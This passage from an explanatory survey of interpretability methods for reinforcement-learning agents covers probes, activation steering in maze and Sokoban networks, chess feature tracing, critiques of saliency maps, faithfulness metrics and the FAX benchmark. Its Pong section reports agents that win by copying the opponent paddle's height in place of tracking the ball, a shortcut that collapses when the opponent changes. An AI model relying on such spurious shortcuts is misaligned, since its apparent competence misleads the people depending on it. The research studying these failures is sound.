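2. *Probe.* The researcher records the activations $g$ in many states and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. A linear probe gives each label $k$ a score, $w_k \cdot g$, and picks the label with the highest score. A second probe, trained on the raw input, serves as a baseline. If it does equally well, the first probe may be working out the label by itself.
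3. *Intervention.* The researcher changes the activations so that the probe gives a different label, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the action changes as predicted. Random changes of the same size show how much any disturbance would do.
4. *Tracing.* The researcher looks for the weights that produce the concept and the weights that use it.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a probe mainly shows that information is present, while an intervention shows that the agent's behaviour depends on it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes these two steps as the method shared by earlier work on chess and Sokoban, and applies them to networks that solve routing problems.

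A researcher can give a concept the wrong name even when an intervention succeeds. Probes for "sign" and "wet floor" would learn the same $w$ from the robot's training data. Adding $w$ to the activations at a dry fork could make the robot take the long way, just as a researcher who had called the concept "wet floor" would have predicted.

### Steering an agent through a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of steering an agent by editing its activations. The agent had learned to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

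About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at another location. The agent often went there instead, though not to every location they tried.

They also replaced the activations in all 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred action at a key junction in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also some other information. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

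### Looking for a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of agent that Guez and others introduced in 2019, plays well without a built-in model of Sokoban's rules. It solves more levels if it gets a few extra steps of computation before it moves. This suggests that it plans ahead, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

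Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the agent's network. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The agent has three recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory, called a cell state, with 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board. Before every move, the agent runs through all three layers three times. Each pass is called a *tick*.

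The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. They defined two concepts:

- *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts have the labels up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so it can't be read directly off the current board.

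Each probe used only the 32 numbers for one square, which requires 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. To account for this, the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which counts all five labels equally. Probes on the cell state did far better than probes on the raw board. When the probes could also use the eight surrounding squares, the raw-board probes improved a lot but the cell-state probes hardly improved, which suggests that the network stores each square's future at that square's own position.

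When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. These observations come from individual levels. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did.

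### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the cell state at a square $(x,y)$ by adding the probe's vector for the label they wanted:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the routes were for the agent and another 200 where the routes were for a box.

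| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes are a weaker baseline than their average success rates suggest. For the agent's path in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can push the agent onto the other one. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing, because random edits almost never worked there. Each set of 200 levels also consists of only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions.

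Bush and colleagues also found that, during training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read both concepts well from its last layer. Many abilities improve during training, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### The same test on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on their own DRC agent, using standard levels too hard to solve greedily. Their box probe predicted the directions of pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

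They also used a more precise edit. Adding $w$ raises a label's score by $\|w\|^2$, whatever the score was before. If $\|w\|^2$ is 4, a score of −6 becomes −2, which may still be too low to change the plan, and a score of 20 becomes 24, which is unnecessary. Their edit raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$ and leaves it alone if it is already higher:

$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - w \cdot h)$$

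With $\alpha = 10$, the −6 becomes 10 and the 20 stays at 20. The scores of the competing labels are also set to zero.

The box edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% if it is enough for one of the three alternative directions to work, leaving out moves that would obviously have got the box stuck. Edits to the agent's path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous measure. In the hand-built levels, the agent's path had been easier to change than the box's. Those levels offered a ready alternative route, and the researchers repeated their edits as the agent moved. On hard levels, the agent usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped.

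Taufeeque and colleagues therefore had good evidence that the network stores and uses a plan for the boxes. They had little evidence that it compares several plans before choosing one, and they found no place where it stores a plan's value.

### Reading the plan from channels and kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, goes on to the last step, tracing. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and found that they could read the plan without probes. Twenty channels each represent pushing a box in one direction and are active on the squares where that push will happen. Ten more do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the remaining 37, eight represent the next action, eight mainly mark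 the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

The plan comes from the network's *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Others extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue.
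3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same extension kernels carry it back along the path and erase the part that led there.
4. Where two paths give different directions for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

A separate group of long-term channels stores moves for later, so one box can cross a square now and another cross it later in a different direction.

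Several experiments support this account. In one level, the researchers made the negative activation at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they repeated the edit across 512 levels, it prevented the erasing in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In a zigzag level, activation faded along the path, so the agent could solve only versions up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 25 × 25.

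Edits to the channels also controlled the agent better than edits based on the 2024 probes. The success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's own path and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, although the second difference is within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the improvement to the probes having also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

It is unclear how much of the agent's behaviour this account explains. Clearing the path channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. This difference is not mainly due to the number of channels, since clearing 37 random path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. These results show where the network keeps its long-term plan, but they don't measure how many moves the account can predict.

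The labels are also only approximate. The researchers used a linear model to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The correlation with the real activations was 66.4% for box channels and 48.0% for channels that combine directions, the latter not much better than the 40.2% for channels with no label. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because the model ignores things like plans that the network evaluated and rejected. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan. The main structures did appear in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

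Whether concept probing counts as reverse-engineering depends on how strictly one defines the term. The study by Bush and colleagues meets both of Barez and colleagues' conditions for mechanistic analysis, since it examines the network's internals and intervenes on them. But Barez and colleagues also want an explanation of how a network transforms and combines information across layers. Bush and colleagues showed that the agent has a plan and uses it, but they inferred the planning method from pictures of the plan as it developed. The later study found much of the method in the weights, but describes the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

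### Why the agent prefers short routes

The agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route. It loses 0.1 points with each step, so the obvious explanation is that it compares route lengths and picks the shortest. Every recording of normal play is consistent with this explanation.

The kernels suggest a different explanation. All paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter path usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the others. To distinguish between the two explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two routes, one 7 squares long and the other 13. They started the network with both routes already partly in its memory. When each route was two squares short of completion, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one.

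This is a single hand-made level, but it shows what internal analysis can add. In normal play, the shortest route is nearly always the first to connect, so a decision tree or a selection of clips would have supported the wrong explanation as well as the right one. Nobody would have thought of this test without knowing how the paths grow. Researchers also needed access to the network's activations to discover that it makes and uses plans many steps ahead, despite being trained without a model of the game. Its benefit from thinking time had only suggested this.

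### Larger agents

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and the maze network has 3.5 million, both tiny by current standards. The most detailed 2026 results on a stronger agent come from chess. Leela Chess Zero learns from games against itself, and its network plays at grandmaster level even without searching through possible moves.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximate each layer of the network with a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They then remove one feature at a time and measure the effect on later features and on the probability of each move. This produces a graph of the features that lead to a given move.

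They checked their interpretations of some features against the rules of chess. One feature is active on the opponent's knights and nowhere else. They interpret another as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen. Such a threat is present in 67% of the cases where the feature is active, but the feature is active for only 10% of all such threats. The simple features are therefore much easier to name than the tactical ones.

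In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They trace this ranking to features that exaggerate the defensive importance of one pawn. Developers would want this kind of explanation, but it covers a single position, and Lin and colleagues present it as a possible cause of the network's blind spots in general.

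An algorithm inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. Jenner and others reported in 2024 that a Leela network represents its own later moves when it solves chess puzzles. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer moves, so someone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move each time. When the researchers edited the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

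The analysis takes more work when the agent acts in a rich environment. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft agent with 250 million weights. The agent samples its actions from the probabilities its network outputs, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. One odd behaviour appeared on the first try and then took more than 500 further episodes to reappear. Their clearest finding was that the agent sometimes attacks a villager in brown clothes who stands under leaves, apparently because it mistakes him for a tree. They discovered this by staging the scene and watching the agent. Their study of the network's internals produced mostly suggestions about what its parts might do.

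### Who chooses the concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. If the Sokoban agent had stored its plan as a list of moves instead of square by square, the probes might have failed even though the agent was planning. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that an agent isn't planning.

*Sparse autoencoders* reduce this problem by learning a large set of features from the activations without labels, while allowing only a few to be active at once. Researchers developed them largely on language models, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies them to robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. To test whether a policy uses a feature, the method fixes the feature at a high value while the policy runs.

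People still have to decide what each feature means. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of a game-playing agent with concepts that people defined, using

$$\text{precision}(j, c) = P(c = 1 \mid z_j > 0),$$

the share of the states with feature $j$ active in which concept $c$ is present. In the delivery robot's training data, a feature that detects signs would have a precision of 100% for "sign" and 100% for "wet floor".

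AI systems could do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of six AI agents the Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but no web access. On average, the team reproduced 75.8% of the original study's 11 main findings. It did better with probes than with interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. The original study was public, so the models may have encountered it in training. But simpler systems built on the same models reproduced only 6% to 19% of the findings, so remembering the study would not have been enough on its own. Du and Chung attribute those low scores partly to the systems' early choice of unsuitable concepts to probe for, which hampered everything they tried afterwards.

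## Checking an explanation against the agent

Suppose a manager receives two explanations of how the delivery robot chooses its route: "if there is a sign, take the long way, otherwise the short way" and "if the floor is wet, take the long way, otherwise the short way". Both rules match the network on every training state, but only the first describes how the network chooses. The easiest tests of such rules need only recordings, while the more informative ones require someone to change the environment or the network.

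### Agreement and return

The usual first test is fidelity on visited states, where both rules score 100%. A low score can rule out an explanation, but a high score is not always strong evidence for one. If nine forks in ten are dry, the rule "always take the short way" scores 90% without using either cue.

The next test is agreement on shifted states, which differ from those in training:

| Fork | Network | Sign rule | Floor rule |
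|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign | short | short | short |
| Wet, sign | long | long | long |
| Wet, no sign | short | short | long |
| Dry, sign | long | long | short |

In the last two rows, the sign rule is always right and the floor rule is always wrong. Dimmer lights or a new carpet would not have separated the two rules as long as signs and water still appeared together. The sign rule's perfect score doesn't prove that the rule is correct. If the signs were yellow, a network that responded to any yellow object would give the same four answers, and it would take a different test, such as placing a yellow bucket at a dry fork, to reveal the difference.

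A third test is to let each rule control the robot and measure its return. In training conditions, both rules earn exactly what the network earns. When the pipe leaks, the floor rule earns 4, while the sign rule and the network earn −7. As with VIPER's trees, the rule that performs better describes the agent less accurately. An accurate description of the robot should lose points where the robot does, so the floor rule's 11-point advantage during a leak is evidence against it.

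### Predicting the effect of a change

A stronger test is to predict the effect of a particular change and then make it. At a wet fork with a sign, someone removes the sign. The robot should still take the long way if it follows the floor rule, but switch to the short way if it follows the sign rule. The network takes the short way, worth −7 instead of 4, so the floor rule is wrong.

Only the sign has changed, so its removal must have caused the switch. If the robot had instead met a wet floor without a sign in another building, the lighting and layout might have differed too.

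How the researcher removes the sign also matters. If they paint a grey rectangle over it in the camera image, the network may respond to the rectangle, which it has never seen before, rather than to the sign's absence. Many saliency maps depend on similar edits. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could not have generated. They therefore changed the game's state and had the game draw the new image.

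They also looked at how often researchers test their interpretations of saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers. Forty claims used a map to explain behaviour, but only three came with further experiments. In one of these, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

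Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own about agents that played Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man:

- *The Breakout agent aims at tunnels.* Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim the ball through it. If so, the highlighting should follow the gap when the wall moves sideways. It became stronger when the wall moved right and weaker when it moved left, and moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.
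- *The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way.* The score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers randomized it, repeatedly reset it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less in every case, usually because it died earlier, but the maps hardly changed.
- *The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies.* Enemies near the player had looked more salient. The researchers found no consistent relationship in 1,000 recorded frames, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

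The second experiment partly vindicates the maps, because changing the score did harm the agent's play. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score. For one type of map, the correlation between the changes in saliency and in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while its table shows that three of the four are significant. All are weak.)

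The enemy experiment used several types of saliency map. In maps made by blurring, nearer enemies had slightly higher saliency in the recordings, but this relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. It probably came from something else that varied with distance.

The Breakout result is harder to interpret because Atrey and colleagues measured whether the saliency maps changed, not where the paddle went, and an agent might aim only at gaps on one side. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

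### Controls

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless explanation would score. One control is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the robot's saliency map still highlights the sign, it may do so only because the sign is the brightest object in the picture. In 2018, Adebayo and others found that some explanation methods produce similar outputs even after such changes, as Kim, Mun and colleagues note in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026). A method that passes this control depends on the weights in some way, but its explanations can still be wrong.

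Interventions need controls too. If the researcher paints over the sign, they should also paint a rectangle of the same size over a bare stretch of wall. If the robot changes its route in both cases, the rectangle itself probably caused the change. When the intervention changes activations, random probes serve as the control. In the Sokoban experiments, the trained probes are evidence for the decoded plan only to the extent that they outperform random ones.

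### Explaining this agent rather than the game

Someone who knows that wet floors are slippery could write the floor rule without seeing the robot. This problem is worse when a language model writes the explanation, because it has enough information about most games to produce a plausible reason for almost any sensible move.

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test whether an explanation fits a particular agent. It uses Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, and three agents trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, another collects as many items as possible, and the third loses points for attacking monsters. Two of these agents may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain the action.

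The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a game state and a question, such as why the agent does not run away from monsters. To score an answer, a language model derives five predictions from it, each consisting of a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. A program makes each change and then runs the agent. The *faithfulness* score is the share of correct predictions.

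The researchers also propose a method called FAX, which checks explanations before users see them:

1. A language model collects evidence with XAI tools and writes a draft.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims.
3. It tests doubtful claims by changing the game state and running the agent, with up to three tests per claim.
4. It rewrites the answer, removes or corrects the claims that failed, and leaves out or qualifies those it could not settle.

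The draft explanation might be that the delivery robot took the long way because the floor was wet. FAX could dry the floor and leave the sign standing. The robot would still take the long way, so FAX would reject the explanation.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of the XAI tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Draft based on the tools, unchecked | 0.17 | 0.99 |
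| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

An explanation's fluency did not indicate whether it was faithful to the agent. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft didn't help, but testing the draft's claims did. In a direct comparison, FAX beat general reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a system that ran the agent equally often but didn't test specific claims.

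Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong, although some errors may come from the language model that wrote them. The test also depends on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes the whole policy. FAX may have another advantage because its answers can report the results of changes it tried, and the scorer might then propose the same changes. In a separate experiment on tabular data, the researchers gave less weight to predictions that copied a change from the explanation, but they describe no such rule for Crafter. They also ran no study with people.

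The tabular experiment shows how general knowledge can raise a benchmark score. On three well-known datasets, including one on diabetes, a language model without any tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Random explanations would be expected to score 0.5. The language model could often guess what a classifier had learned, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model fell to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, but 0.68 according to its text.

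FAX can also reject a true claim. In the earlier example, the robot takes the long way if it sees either a sign or water. At a fork with both, drying the floor does not change its route. FAX would count this as evidence against the claim that water makes the robot take the long way, even though water alone would have been enough.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Whether "because of the water" is a faithful explanation of that robot's choice depends on the measure. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the long way for input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation names. Two common measures are

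$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}),$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the named features and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the named features are enough to support the choice. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the choice depends on them. At the fork with both cues, the explanation "water" scores 1 − 1 = 0 on both measures. This is an excellent result for sufficiency and a poor one for comprehensiveness.

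Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They also consider *infidelity*, which applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It measures the squared error when those numbers are used to predict how the model's score will change. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 for the input in question:

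| Explanation | Two top features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. The researchers built this model to make the metrics disagree, so the example does not show how often they disagree in practice.

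They argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different claim. An explanation that lists "sign and water" does not specify whether the robot's choice depends on these features or whether they are enough to produce it. The right measure therefore depends on what people will use the explanation for. A manager who wants to remove the signs needs to know whether the robot's choice depends on them, while one who wants to put a sign in front of a fresh spill needs to know whether a sign is enough to produce that choice.

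Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides the joint effect equally gives 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, so the notice would leave out the most useful thing for the applicant to check.

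The analysis covers prediction models rather than agents. All eight measures it covers depend only on how the model's output responds to changed inputs, so none of them could distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs but compute them differently.

### Testing claims about the network's internals

Mechanistic claims can be wrong in similar ways. A probe may decode "wet floor" from the robot's activations even if the network never uses this information to choose a route, just as a rule may agree with the network on visited states without describing how the network chooses.

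Intervening on the activations is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Adding a large vector to the activations can produce a pattern that no camera image would cause, much as a grey rectangle produces an image that the robot would never see. The robot might then change its route through connections that play no part in its normal behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about such "dormant pathways". Makelov and others warned in 2023 that activating them can misrepresent how a model works. Wu and others replied in 2024 that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model. That may be enough for steering the robot, but not for learning why it normally takes the long way. It is safer to use activations recorded from a real image, as the maze researchers did when they copied activations from another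 maze. However, combining activations from two images can also produce a pattern that neither image would cause.

Even a perfect test result may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates.

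They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's internal steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. An intervention test is stronger than a comparison of outputs, but here it could not determine which algorithm the network used.

In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. The problem may be less severe in networks that perform complex tasks, since XOR has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show that it will.

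Different circuits can still reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five small language models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and ran an automated circuit search three times in each condition, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare words generally also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models apparently used the same computation each time, and the search selected different parts of it.

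Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and found that the tests distinguished the two circuits.

The way researchers score a circuit can also make it look better than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from the components in a circuit, including those the search did not select. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

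Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Suppose every search on the robot found the same connections from the pattern for "sign" to the choice of route, but different connections elsewhere. A researcher could then be more confident in the link from the sign to the route than in the rest of any one circuit.

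## Finding a hidden shortcut in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player gets a point when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 wins. An agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Trained agents easily beat the computer-controlled opponent, which most researchers call the enemy. In 2024, researchers found that some of these agents largely followed the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. They noticed this in a readable agent, confirmed it by changing the game, and then trained an agent without the problem.

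### An earlier suspicion

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had already suspected that a Pong agent relied too heavily on its opponent. Their agent won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

They then made blur-based saliency maps, in which the saliency of a patch is

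$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the policy's output before the network turns it into probabilities, $I$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, it highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

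The maps are weak evidence for this. The blur affects only the latest frame, but the network also has a memory of earlier frames. If that memory already contained enough information to predict the ball's path, blurring the ball once would hardly change the network's action, even if it relied on the ball completely. Playing the agent against an opponent that moved differently would have tested this directly, but the researchers did not do so.

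They did test their method on a shortcut they had created. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed each move. The maps clearly highlighted the hints for these agents, but not for control agents with random hints. After seeing the maps, 58% of 31 students judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, up from 35%. This was an easy case, though, because a good player has no reason to look at the hint pixels. A good player might well watch the enemy's paddle, so a map that highlights it doesn't look suspicious.

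### An agent that has to use named objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model that passes on only concepts people have named, such as an object's position. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

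1. It lists the objects on the screen and their properties. In these experiments, the positions came from the game's memory, so the agent did not have to find the objects in the image.
2. It uses fixed formulas to calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. It chooses an action based on these numbers. The researchers first trained a small neural network to do this, then used VIPER to distill it into a decision tree.

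The tree plays the game itself, so it is the SCoBot's actual policy and only a surrogate for the small network it replaced. These are the average scores in ordinary Pong:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 |
| SCoBot without the enemy (trained later) | 17.5 |
| Pixel-based network | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

The researchers traced the first SCoBot's decision through the tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This problem is not visible in these scores.

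This works because the game makes the enemy follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights. (Another common measure, Kendall's rank correlation, gave 96.4%.)

A rough calculation shows how useful the enemy's position is. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Predicting it from the enemy's height leaves a typical error of

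$$45 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

An agent that centres its paddle on the predicted height has 8 pixels to spare on either side, so it should return most balls. The enemy sometimes falls too far behind the ball, which is how the agent scores. But the ball is then moving away from the agent, so a poor estimate of its height does no harm.

The enemy's paddle therefore plays the same role as the delivery robot's warning sign. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents rely on the paddle more than the ball because the ball flickers, though they did not test this explanation.

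### Changing the enemy

To check what the tree suggested, the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. Without retraining, the SCoBot, the pixel-based network and pixel-based DQN agents all fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like evidence of sensible play. The maps correctly showed that the enemy mattered, but not that the agents could not return the ball without seeing it.

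The test was essential for the pixel-based network because the tree came from a different network with different inputs. The tree could suggest what to test, but it was not evidence of how the pixel-based network played.

Hiding the enemy is still an imperfect test because, like painting over the robot's warning sign, it gives the pixel-based network images unlike any it has seen. The SCoBot has a similar problem. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) reports that the SCoBot software enters zeros for missing objects, which could confuse even a tree that relied on the enemy only slightly.

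A second version of the game largely avoids these problems. The enemy stays visible and every object looks normal, but the enemy stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, so it no longer tracks the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tested six pixel-based agents on this version. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly.

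| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Enemy stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. This is good evidence that the shortcut is common, especially because most of the agents came from public collections. The replication is not fully independent, because some researchers worked on both studies.

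The change does not seem to make the game harder. People who had practised the ordinary version did better when the enemy stood still, but they always played that version last, so the extra practice may have helped.

A score of −15 is better than random play, but it doesn't show that the agents partly follow the ball. The enemy stops at the height where it hit the ball, so if the ball then travels horizontally, an agent that copies the enemy's height will return the ball.

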